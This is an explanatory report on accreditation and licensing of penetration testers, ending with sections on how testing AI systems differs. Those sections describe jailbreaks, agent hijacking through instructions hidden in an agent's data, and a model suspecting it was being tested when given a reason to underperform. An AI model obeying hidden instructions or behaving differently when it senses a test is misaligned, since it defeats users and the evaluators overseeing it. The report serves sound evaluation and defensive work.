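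Strict evaluation may not have caused the difference, since a manufacturer that pays for it may build safer products anyway. The certificate would still help a buyer choose between products. This research was possible because lists of certified products and known vulnerabilities are both public, whereas nobody publishes a list of the flaws that penetration testers missed.

Common Criteria also has trouble with consistency. In interviews for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), people involved in the scheme described visible differences between laboratories' practices in the US and Europe. Those who worked with DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, were much more positive about its consistency and credited a deliberate effort by its evaluators. If two CREST assessors would reach different decisions about the same penetration-testing firm, the firm's accreditation partly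 depends on which assessor it got, so it predicts the quality of the firm's work less well.

### How much a badge can tell a buyer

Even without data, a hypothetical example can show what a scheme would have to achieve. Suppose a country has 100 testing firms, 40 good and 60 weak, and all apply for accreditation. Suppose also that the scheme passes 90% of the good firms and 50% of the weak ones.

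The scheme therefore accredits 36 good firms and 30 weak ones. A buyer who picks an accredited firm at random has a 55% chance of getting a good one (36 out of 66). Of the 34 firms that fail, four (12%) are good. If the scheme passed 80% of weak firms, it would accredit 48 of them, and only 43% of accredited firms would be good.

| Good firms that pass | Weak firms that pass | Accredited firms that are good | Unaccredited firms that are good |
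|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 86% | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |

In the middle row, an accredited firm is more than four times as likely to be good as an unaccredited one, yet nearly half of accredited firms are weak. CREST could therefore truthfully say that accreditation helps clients tell good firms from weak ones, even though it doesn't guarantee that a firm is good.

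Under the lenient scheme, the badge hardly helps a buyer, who would have a 40% chance of finding a good firm by picking at random from all 100. Failing is more informative than passing, because a firm that cannot meet such a low standard is probably weak. But most buyers can see only that a firm is not on the list, not whether it failed or never applied.

The share of weak firms that pass matters so much because most firms here are weak. Keeping that share low is probably hard for a scheme that reviews only documents, since a weak firm can hire someone to write a good testing method. The results would be even worse if weak firms were more eager to apply because they needed the badge more, as seems to have happened with some website trust seals.

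No scheme publishes the data needed to fill in this table with real figures. A scheme would have to publish how many applicants it rejects, and someone would have to test both the firms that passed and the ones that failed.

### Why comparing accredited firms understates a scheme's value

Many complaints about accreditation come from clients who have used several accredited firms and found some much worse than others. Clients would find the same in the middle row of the table, where the accredited group has 36 good firms and 30 weak ones. Clients who hire only from the accredited list don't encounter the 30 weak firms that the scheme kept out, so they miss most of its successes.

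The same problem affects exams. Suppose researchers give everyone who sat an exam the same realistic test job a year later, and find a correlation of 0.5 between exam score and performance on that job, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The exam would be useful. But if only the top half pass and the researchers follow only those who pass, the correlation drops to about 0.33, assuming scores follow a bell curve and the relationship is a straight line. If only the top fifth pass, it drops to about 0.26.

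People who passed the exam are more alike in the skill it measures, so other things, such as motivation or luck, account for more of the remaining differences in their performance. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it doesn't mean the exam has become worse at predicting performance. It is a particular problem for research on penetration testers because employers often require a certificate, so people who failed may never get the job.

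Comparing accredited firms with all others can also mislead. The unaccredited group includes good firms that never applied, or that could not apply because CHECK was closed to new applicants, which makes the scheme look less useful. But accredited firms may be larger and pay better, so they might find more flaws even if the assessment detected nothing about their skill.

A buyer only needs to know whether accredited firms are better, but a government considering compulsory accreditation also needs to know why. If accreditation only identifies firms that were already good, requiring it of every firm will not improve the rest.

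### How to measure predictive validity

A good study of the OSCP would recruit people before they took the exam and follow them whether they passed or failed. Some months later, everyone would test the same system for the same pay. Including people who failed avoids range restriction, and paying them properly makes it less likely that only the confident ones come back. OffSec would have to share the exam results, but an independent team should run the study and agree in advance to publish whatever it finds.

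Each tester would get a private copy of a medium-sized company's network and website to test, so that no one could break something another tester needed. The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, a student contest, already has a similar setup. Each team of six attacks the same fictional company, then writes and presents a report, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Penetration Testing*. In *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition*, Meyers, Almassari and colleagues (2022) used the event to study how the teams discovered vulnerabilities and moved through the network.

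The researchers might plant 40 flaws drawn from real client reports, including some that are harmless alone but serious in combination. They would need a trial run to check that the flaws ranged from easy to hard, because a flaw that everybody or nobody finds cannot separate good testers from weak ones. Randomly assigning testers to one of two versions of the system would make the result less likely to depend on one odd set of flaws.

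A time limit of 40 hours over a working week would be reasonable. That is at the short end for a commercial test, but four times the ten hours that Lin and colleagues asked for. The researchers should also record what each person had found after ten hours. If the ranking hardly changed after that, later studies could stop at ten hours and be much cheaper.

Testers should be free to use their normal tools, including AI, because clients benefit from those tools on real jobs. But every tester should have the same AI model, and the researchers should keep the logs. They should also run the model many times without a human. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that even its most reliable model fully exploited the same target in only 85% of attempts, and warns against relying on single runs. If the model alone finds nearly all the planted flaws, the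 study will reveal little about the testers, and the researchers will need a harder system.

**Scoring.** The main measure would be the share of planted flaws each tester finds, with a separate result for the serious ones. Testers should also get credit for genuine flaws that the researchers did not plant. False alarms must count as well. A tester who reports 80 problems, 20 of them real, has found more flaws than one who reports 20, 16 of them real, but has also raised 60 false alarms rather than four. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) found the same trade-off in AI testing tools, some of which found more real vulnerabilities while others raised fewer false alarms but missed more. Two people should mark each report without knowing whether its author passed the exam, and the researchers should publish how often the markers disagreed.

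**Number of testers.** One strong or weak performer can distort a small study. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), which compared methods of finding flaws, used a whole class of graduate students for this reason. The number of testers needed depends on how much they vary and how big a difference the researchers want to detect. The usual formula for two equal groups is

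n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

where n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary) and d is the difference between the groups' averages. The 15.7 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

In Lin and colleagues' trial, the standard deviation was about 3.6 findings. Suppose a good tester averages nine valid findings and a weak one five, and the exam sorts candidates as accurately as the schemes in the earlier table.

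| Weak candidates who pass | Average findings, passed | Average findings, failed | Testers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 5.5 | 70 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 6.0 | About 400 |

A sensible target would be 70 testers who passed the exam and 70 who failed, plus some extra to allow for dropouts. Lin and colleagues give a rate of $60 an hour for professional testers, so 140 people working 40 hours each would cost $336,000. A study of this size would probably miss the small benefit of a very lenient exam, but a benefit that small would be of little use to buyers.

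These numbers are rough because ten people are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.6, so the middle row could require from about 35 to 235 people in each group. The researchers should test perhaps 30 people first, measure how much their results vary, and then set the final sample size.

The researchers should also record each person's years of experience and give them a two-hour practical task. If either predicts coverage as well as the exam does, employers have little reason to pay for the certificate. If the exam improves the prediction after accounting for experience, it measures something a CV does not show.

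To compare firms, researchers would have to order tests in secret, as with the payment card scans, through a real company willing to act as the client. They would order the same one-week test from accredited and unaccredited firms of similar size and price. This would cost much more than testing individuals, and a small scheme might not have 70 firms to test. But it would measure what a client buys, including the firm's choice of testers.

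Results from a planted system, however realistic, may not carry over to real clients' systems. To find out whether they do, the researchers could follow some of the same testers into their jobs and, with the clients' permission, pay other teams to retest a random sample of the systems those testers had worked on. Each system would need two or three retests, because competent testers find different flaws and a second team will nearly always find something the first one missed. The researchers could then see whether testers who had passed the exam missed fewer serious flaws than those who had failed it.

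## What happens when buyers or the law require accreditation?

No published study seems to show that accredited testers find more flaws, but some buyers and governments already require accreditation. A firm without it may lose a few customers or its whole business, depending on who makes the rule.

| Arrangement | Example | What a firm without it cannot sell |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary recognition | CREST accreditation | Nothing, though some buyers will prefer a rival |
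| Condition of contract | Quarterly card scans | Scans that count towards the card industry's standard |
| Law that binds the buyer | EU rules on testing banks | Threat-led tests for those banks |
| Licence | Singapore's licence for testers | Any penetration test |

A scheme can move from one row to another. For example, CREST accreditation is voluntary until a client writes it into a tender, which makes it a condition of that contract.

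### Singapore licenses everyone who sells a penetration test

Section 24 of Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, which LawPlayer reproduces, makes it a crime to sell or advertise penetration tests without a licence. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$50,000 and two years in prison. A company may test a related company without a licence.

Singapore began licensing penetration testers in April 2022 and gave firms until October to apply. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) put the fee at S$500 for individuals and S$1,000 for businesses. GoBusiness' *Penetration Testing Service Licence* lists freelancers, subcontractors and resellers among those who need one. Someone who sells $20 tests on an online marketplace would therefore need a licence to serve clients in Singapore.

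According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Licensing framework for cybersecurity service providers under the Cybersecurity Act 2018*, the law has two main requirements. A firm's directors and managers must be "fit and proper", and the firm must keep basic records of its services for at least three years. An official can check both without examining any of the firm's tests.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore added another requirement in February 2026. Its *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) gives licensees until 31 December 2026 to obtain the third tier of the Cyber Trust mark, a national certificate, or the international equivalent, ISO 27001. The mark covers the security of the firm's own people, processes and technology. This protects clients' data, but a firm with secure systems can still be poor at finding flaws in other people's.

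Licensees must also "exercise due care and skill", and the agency could suspend or revoke a careless tester's licence. But the licence conditions don't mention checking a sample of reports or setting a practical test, so the agency would probably hear of careless work only if a client complained.

The agency calls its approach "light-touch", but Singapore has stricter rules where an attack could do more damage. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* reports that the rules for critical infrastructure also refer to "CREST or equivalent accreditations and certifications", and that owners must run a simulated attack at least every 24 months.

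### The EU tells banks which testers they may use

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the legal duty on the bank instead of the tester. The largest banks and some other financial firms, such as payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, must normally commission threat-led penetration tests. A separate firm studies who is likely to attack the bank and how, and the testers then imitate those attackers on live systems for at least 12 weeks. Hardly anyone at the bank knows about the test. A tester who doesn't meet DORA's conditions can still sell ordinary penetration tests to anyone.

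Article 27 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability" with specific expertise in this kind of work. They must either hold certification from an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also have insurance, and an audit report or other independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test properly (Springlex, 2022).

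The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets more exact terms. For each test, external testers must have:

- a detailed CV and copies of certifications that are appropriate under "recognised market standards"
- at least five references from earlier penetration-testing and red-team jobs
- a manager with at least five years' experience in such work, and at least two other testers with two years each
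- at least five earlier jobs between the members of the team
- insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who do not meet all of these conditions if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk and records those steps. The Commission allows this because a bank may not be able to find testers who meet every condition. Banks that the EU classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms covered by the rules may use their own staff, but must bring in external testers for every third test.

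DORA's certification requirement is weak because a tester can follow a code of conduct instead. Its reference to certification by an accreditation body is also confusing, because accreditation bodies in the ISO and IEC sense do not certify testers themselves. In June 2024 someone asked the European supervisors whether testers without formal certificates could qualify by following industry standards, and whether certificates from American bodies would count. EIOPA's *DORA 100* lists the question as "Rejected", which does not mean the answer was no.

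Most of the Commission's conditions concern a tester's past. Years of experience are a weak guide to skill, and references come from clients, who often cannot judge the work. DORA's better safeguard is probably the public authority that oversees each test. It appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, and takes part in every phase. The Commission expects these managers to be skilled enough to challenge the testers' plans. Unlike someone who reads only the final report, they can see what the testers tried and skipped. But an authority could hardly oversee thousands of ordinary one-week tests this closely.

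### A European certificate for security services is still a draft

The EU is also preparing a certification scheme for "managed security services", a legal category that includes penetration testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began a feasibility study in June 2024. The Commission formally requested a scheme in April 2025, and a working group of experts first met that October.

ENISA's *Have your say on the certification of EU Managed Security Services* (2026) announced the first draft of the certification scheme on 24 July. So far the draft covers only incident response, meaning help for an organisation under attack. Every certified service would have to meet the same requirements on matters such as secure design, continuity and day-to-day management, whether its assurance level is basic, substantial or high. Each type of service would also have its own requirements.

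ENISA has not published requirements for penetration testing, so it is not yet clear whether certifiers would give testers a practical test or only read their procedures. ENISA's *Draft candidate EUMSS Scheme v1.1 for Public Review* (2026) set a deadline of 13 September for comments, and the agency does not appear to have announced a next step since. Firms that supply the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which supports the response to major incidents, will need a certificate within two years of the scheme taking effect.

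### What a requirement can improve

Unlike a voluntary badge, a licence sets a minimum standard for everyone who sells the service, so it can also help buyers who ignore badges or have never heard of them. Singapore's standard is low, but it should make it harder for someone with a fraud conviction to get paid access to other companies' systems.

A requirement also makes removal a more serious threat, because a firm that loses its Singapore licence must stop selling penetration tests there.

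Legal rules can also settle what a service includes. Knowles and colleagues found no agreement on this for ordinary penetration tests, but a bank that orders a threat-led test under DORA is unlikely to have this problem, because the Commission describes each stage of the work.

However, a requirement brings in customers who want the certificate more than the test. Suppose a lender tells the housing association to have its website tested by an accredited firm. The association can choose the cheapest firm on the list and leave its weakest systems out of the test, and the lender may not find out. Card merchants have the same incentive when they order their quarterly scans. Compulsory accreditation doesn't fix this unless someone other than the customer looks at the work.

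### When weak applicants want the badge most

A badge is especially useful to a firm that customers would otherwise distrust. If assessors check little, the firms that least deserve a badge may be the most eager to apply, which economists call adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for this among websites that displayed privacy seals from two American bodies, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

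Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail it received. It also downloaded the programs each site offered, installed them on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. He compared about half a million popular sites.

| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
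|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Lax checking alone cannot explain this, because if TRUSTe had given out seals at random, both groups would have held them at about the same rate. Untrustworthy sites were probably more eager to get the seal.

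BBBOnLine's figures look better, but with only three untrustworthy sites the difference could easily be chance. Edelman wrote that this result held among complex sites, meaning those with forms or downloads, but his table links the BBBOnLine seal to slightly less trustworthy sites in that group, which could also be chance. TRUSTe's poor result remained statistically significant in that group.

Edelman noted that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, while BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail. Both charged the sites they certified, up to about $8,000 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine. Charging applicants gives a certifier a reason to be lenient, but it probably wasn't the main difference between these two. BBBOnLine's thoroughness also had drawbacks. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

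The study has other limits. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for things that neither seal restricted, such as sending too much email, so a site could fail its tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But Edelman argued that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good behaviour in general. The study also covered websites rather than testing firms, whose clients are businesses and may examine a badge more closely.

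TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed, that every site it certified had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its customer list by mistake and had never been certified. These points are fair for individual sites, but a 12% failure rate doesn't show that TRUSTe was failing the right applicants.

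The same thing could happen to testers. In the earlier example of a country with 40 good testing firms and 60 weak ones, every firm applied, and the scheme passed 90% of the good ones and 50% of the weak ones, so 55% of accredited firms were good. Now suppose that all the weak firms apply but only half of the good ones do, because the others already have loyal clients. With assessors who are just as accurate as before, the scheme accredits 18 good firms and 30 weak ones. Only 38% of accredited firms are good, compared with 42% of the rest, so a buyer would do slightly better choosing an unaccredited firm.

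A licence solves this problem because good firms must apply too, which raises the share of good firms on the list back to 55%. But 34 firms, four of them good, must stop selling tests, and the remaining 66 may charge more. If weak firms then learn to write the documents that assessors like to see, the licence will hardly help buyers.

### What it costs small firms, and how often anyone is removed

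Singapore's licence fee is small, so the certificate is likely to be the larger expense. If a certificate cost S$10,000 a year, it would add S$500 to each test's cost for a freelancer who does 20 tests a year, but only S$50 for a firm that does 200.

Small firms raised this in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's consultation, which drew 17 responses. Some respondents suggested an "Independent Assurance Pack", which would let small firms and freelancers rely on checks they had already passed. The agency promised to study alternatives but kept the requirement and the deadline. It also refused to accept reports from SOC 2 audits, a common kind of security audit, because the reports vary in scope and rigour.

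The agency dropped a plan to require a separate data protection certificate by the end of 2027. Several respondents had said that penetration testers see little personal data. This is not always true, since the testers in the housing association example could read the whole tenant database. However, the Cyber Trust mark already includes data protection.

Strict requirements can leave buyers with few firms to choose from. UK regulators require banks to take a threat-led test under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme every three years, and CREST accredits the testers. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* reports that only 16 firms were accredited in 2025, while CREST has more than 500 members. The list may be short because CREST is selective or because few firms want the work. Either way, removing one firm would cut the list by 6% without reducing the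 number of tests banks need, so regulators have a reason to tolerate a mediocre firm.

Figures on removals are scarce. Singapore's agency does not appear to have published how many licences it has granted, refused or revoked. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in its first ten years and had required no changes in response to 3,416 complaints since 2003. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of the company Gratis Internet.

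A certifier might remove few companies because nearly all of them behave well, or because it fails to check them, as TRUSTe's case suggests. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The FTC (2015) approved a final order that banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. TRUSTe's chief executive called the lapses isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. A certifier that charges some customers thousands of dollars a year could treat that as a routine expense.

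### Should the law require accreditation?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that a bad test harms people besides the buyer. If the housing association hires a careless tester and an intruder steals its database, the tenants, who had no say in choosing the tester, lose their privacy. Even an association that knew exactly what it was buying might spend too little, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

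An opponent can accept all this and reply that it justifies a requirement only if the requirement works. Officials can check for convictions, insurance and secure systems fairly reliably, so a licence like Singapore's is reasonable for those purposes. They have no comparable evidence that document reviews, references or years of experience identify the testers who find more flaws. A law that requires these as proof of skill would raise prices and might make buyers less careful, because they would assume that the government had checked the testers' skill.

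The main argument against a requirement is that it protects established firms and may keep out talented newcomers. Established firms can spread the costs over more clients, already have references, and often help write the standard. Supporters of DORA's approach can partly answer this by pointing out that the Commission counts references from ordinary penetration tests as well as red-team jobs, so a new firm can earn them from clients outside banking. Under a licence, by contrast, a firm that the assessors wrongly reject cannot sell tests to anyone, so it cannot build a record that would prove them wrong.

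So a skill requirement is easier to defend when it applies only to buyers whose failure would hurt many other people. Mistakes in the assessment then do less damage, and there are few enough tests for the authority to send observers. Requiring a licence across the whole market would need much better evidence. Singapore is well placed to collect some because every seller must apply. The agency could publish how many applicants it refuses and secretly hire a sample of licensees to test a system with planted flaws.

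## How does testing an AI system differ from testing a network?

Suppose the housing association adds a chatbot to its website. Tenants describe a problem, and the chatbot looks up their records, gives advice and books a repair. The association rents the language model behind the chatbot from an AI developer and adds its own instructions, database connection and booking software.

A penetration-testing firm could test the database and the booking software in the usual way, but the model is harder to test. The older schemes make three assumptions that are much less likely to hold for AI: that testers look for flaws of known severity, that a second person can reproduce the first one's findings, and that a pass still means much the same a year or two later.

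### Nobody has agreed on a list of flaws

The card industry can pass or fail a scan by CVSS score because people agree on how to score flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that no such agreement existed for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that bypass a model's safeguards. It proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4, covering cybersecurity only. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it.

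On this scale, a jailbreak's score can fall even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored highly then but would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw. An examiner's marking scheme could go out of date in the same way.

OWASP has drafted a scoring system that extends CVSS to AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools such as email. OWASP calls the draft a "living framework" and expects its list of ten core risks to change.

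Without an agreed list of flaws, the people who write a test have to decide what counts as one, and they can get it wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. An exam built on these requests would reward testers for reporting problems that don't exist.

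Standard test cases also miss attacks designed for a particular model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of whether instructions hidden in an agent's data could make it do something harmful. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. A firm that ran only the standard attacks would have given its client a far more reassuring report.

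A shared set of attacks is still useful as a minimum. MLCommons (2026), a consortium developing a jailbreak benchmark, invites researchers to contribute new techniques for later releases. But to test whether a firm can do what CAISI's team did, an accreditation body would have to give the firm an unfamiliar system and enough time to devise its own attacks.

An examiner can still plant flaws in a test chatbot, for example by connecting it to records it should not be able to read. The underlying model will have other flaws the examiner doesn't know about, so the score would not measure what share of the whole system's flaws a candidate found.

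### A finding is a rate, not a yes or no

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time. Suppose an attack makes the association's chatbot reveal another tenant's repair request in 2% of attempts. If a tester tries it 50 times, the chance of seeing it work at least once is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If two equally competent testers each make 50 attempts, 46% of the time one will report a leak and the other won't.

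| Attempts by each tester | Chance that a tester sees the leak | Chance that two testers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 30% |
| 50 | 64% | 46% |
| 150 | 95% | 9% |

Penetration testers also produce different lists of flaws, but mainly because they look in different places, whereas these two testers tried the same attack on the same system.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. If an attack fails fifty times in a row, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. A 2% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times for almost nothing.

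Schemes such as the OSCP and CHECK rely on reproducible findings. If an attack on a chatbot works 2% of the time, an assessor who repeats it once will probably see it fail, and might conclude that the tester made it up. An AI tester should report the success rate, such as three successes in 150 attempts, along with the model version and settings.

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that conditions on the developer's servers can make replies correlated, which makes the results less certain than they appear. Success rates also vary from task to task. CAISI's attacks on five tasks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time when CAISI allowed 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt,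 almost all of them would have succeeded within 25, so the average probably includes some attacks that hardly ever worked.

Testers can also make an attack look stronger by giving it more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which got 392 replies per request, and 31% for a rival, which got only one. With 392 replies, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers then sent Llama 2, an old model, some harmful requests 50 times each without any special technique. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, while the best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88%. The two studies judged replies slightly differently, but the gap is small enough to suggest that much of the specialised attack's success came from repetition.

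Someone also has to judge each reply, and testers often give this job to another AI model. In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so it scores one at 46% and the other at 60%. When failures are rare, the judge's error can be larger than the true failure rate. If a judge catches 90% of a chatbot's leaks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a true leak rate of 2% would be measured as 6.7%. An accreditation body should therefore ask how often a firm checks its judge's decisions by hand.

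Some clients don't need to know how often a system fails. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red teaming only aims to show that a failure is possible, and one well-documented example is enough for that. A scheme should require the firm to tell the client whether it is selling an estimate of the failure rate or evidence that a failure can happen.

### The system can change after the test

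Ordinary websites change too, which is why the card industry requires a new penetration test after any significant change. But the association would normally know that it had changed its website, whereas the developer of a rented model can alter the model or its safeguards without the association doing anything. Anthropic, for example, says the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its Claude Fable 5 model might change in response to feedback.

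Tests before a model's release have the same problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers examined several versions of its safeguards. After they found one attack, the company restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, so the earlier results described a system that Anthropic no longer used. An update can also undo an earlier fix, so *Reality Check* (2025) recommends repeating red-team exercises periodically.

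Some flaws cannot be fixed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that researchers have studied one weakness of image-recognition systems for over a decade with little progress. The card industry insists on a clean retest, but a scheme for AI testers cannot do so for such flaws. At best, a tester can recommend making attacks harder and limiting the damage, perhaps by giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in tenant's records.

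CREST and CERT-In leave three years between full assessments, and the OSCP never expires. Those intervals are harder to justify for AI testing, where both the systems and the attacks change so fast. OWASP describes AI agents in 2026 as still moving from experiments into sustained use, so a tester who passed an exam in 2023 probably never had to attack one. Skills such as agreeing a scope or calculating a success rate stay useful for longer. A scheme could examine those skills every few years and set a short practical test on current systems every year.

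### No single expert can judge every harm

If the chatbot reveals another tenant's address, a penetration tester will recognise the problem. If a tenant reports a smell of gas and the chatbot offers a routine appointment next Tuesday, the tester might notice the danger, but would need a gas engineer to judge the chatbot's other safety advice. A separate question is whether the chatbot treats tenants differently because of their names.

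Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about whether an AI system could harm users' mental health, and chemists or virologists about whether it could help someone build weapons. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that more than 70 experts took part when Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5. Few testing firms could keep such a range of experts on staff.

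A single exam therefore cannot show that someone is competent to test AI in general. CHECK already requires team leaders to qualify separately in infrastructure or web applications, but both are computing skills. An AI scheme could offer separate credentials for security, dangerous advice and unfair treatment. It could also assess whether a firm recognises the limits of its knowledge and brings in the right specialists, which a practical exam for individuals would not reveal.

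Specialists also affect how a firm ranks its findings. One of CAISI's five tasks was to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to make it steal and delete a user's files and demand a ransom, which succeeded less often but would do far more damage. For some harms, such as stereotyping, even experts may disagree about whether a reply is a failure, so two examiners could mark the same report differently.

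### Results depend on what the developer allows

A client that owns a network can give the tester passwords and diagrams. The association can do the same for its own software, but only the developer can let a tester examine the model's internal workings or switch off its safeguards.

Anthropic gave government testers internal documents, live scores from its classifiers, and versions of its models with and without safeguards. The company says this access helped them find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. That is plausible, although it did not compare them with equally skilled testers who had less access. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of two OpenAI products after receiving similar access.

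Differences in access therefore make past reports a weaker guide to a tester's skill in AI testing. When the NCSC compares CHECK reports, it knows that clients usually control the systems in scope and so can give testers access. An assessor who reads a thin report on a chatbot cannot tell whether the tester was weak or the developer allowed little access. The report should at least state what access the tester had. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends shared terms for this, from black-box (inputs and outputs only) to white-box (full access to the model).

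The results of an AI test can also depend on the tester's budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of a model's hacking ability in which a tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and the model was still improving at the largest budget. A small firm could follow the same method and still underestimate what a model can do because it couldn't afford more computing.

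The model may also recognise the test. When Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, in 52% of samples the model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. It answered correctly anyway, but a tester who couldn't see that reasoning would have had no reason to treat the results with caution. Scanning vendors also know when the card industry is testing them, but an AI model may recognise a test even when the tester has told nobody about it.

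### What carries over from penetration testing

Sinha and colleagues reject the argument that AI is so different from software that its testers need separate rules and institutions. They reason that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the software around it. They cite a review of published work on red teaming, in which none of the 99 papers on AI described agreeing terms with the client before the test, and none of the 69 papers on conventional security described an attack on an AI component. Researchers may leave routine steps out of their papers, but the result suggests that each group has something to learn from the other.

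**Scoping** is almost the same as for a network test, but the association and the testers must also agree on how many attempts the testers will make and who will judge the replies. If the contract with the developer forbids such tests, the association also needs the developer's permission.

**Evidence and reporting** need more detail in AI testing than in network testing. CREST's "defensible" test lets the client ask for logs. These are even more useful for AI because someone else can judge the recorded replies again. Chouldechova and colleagues found that mistakes in measuring success are often impossible to correct later without detailed records. OpenAI recommends that reports state what claim the test supports, which system and safeguards the testers used, how many attempts they made, and how they validated the result. An assessor could check most of this without repeating the test.

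Confidentiality is still essential, because the report may contain a working attack. But the flaw in the association's old website affected only the association, while a flaw in a rented model may affect every company that uses it. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. An accredited firm's contract should therefore let it warn the developer. Giving that warning may not be simple, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

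Conduct rules still cover matters such as personal data and staying within the agreed scope. They should also protect the testers, who may spend days reading disturbing replies. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting this exposure and offering support afterwards.

AI testers still need conventional security skills. CAISI attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the agent, and succeeded about half the time. A tester who knew only models or only software would probably have missed the combination. Microsoft's red team likewise tests whole products, as described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, firms applying for CREST's new AI testing accreditation must already hold its penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together.

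## Which schemes now accredit firms that test AI systems?

Two schemes now accredit firms that test other organisations' AI systems. CREST opened its Security Testing of AI accreditation in August 2026 and had accredited four firms by 11 November. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 14 October and announced its first five firms the same day. None of the five is among CREST's four. The foundation is a subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). CREST's accreditation covers security, while AI TAP covers safety and reliability.

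CREST also accredits penetration testers for how they use AI in their own work. That accreditation opened a month earlier and has a similar name, but it is not evidence that a firm can test a client's AI system.

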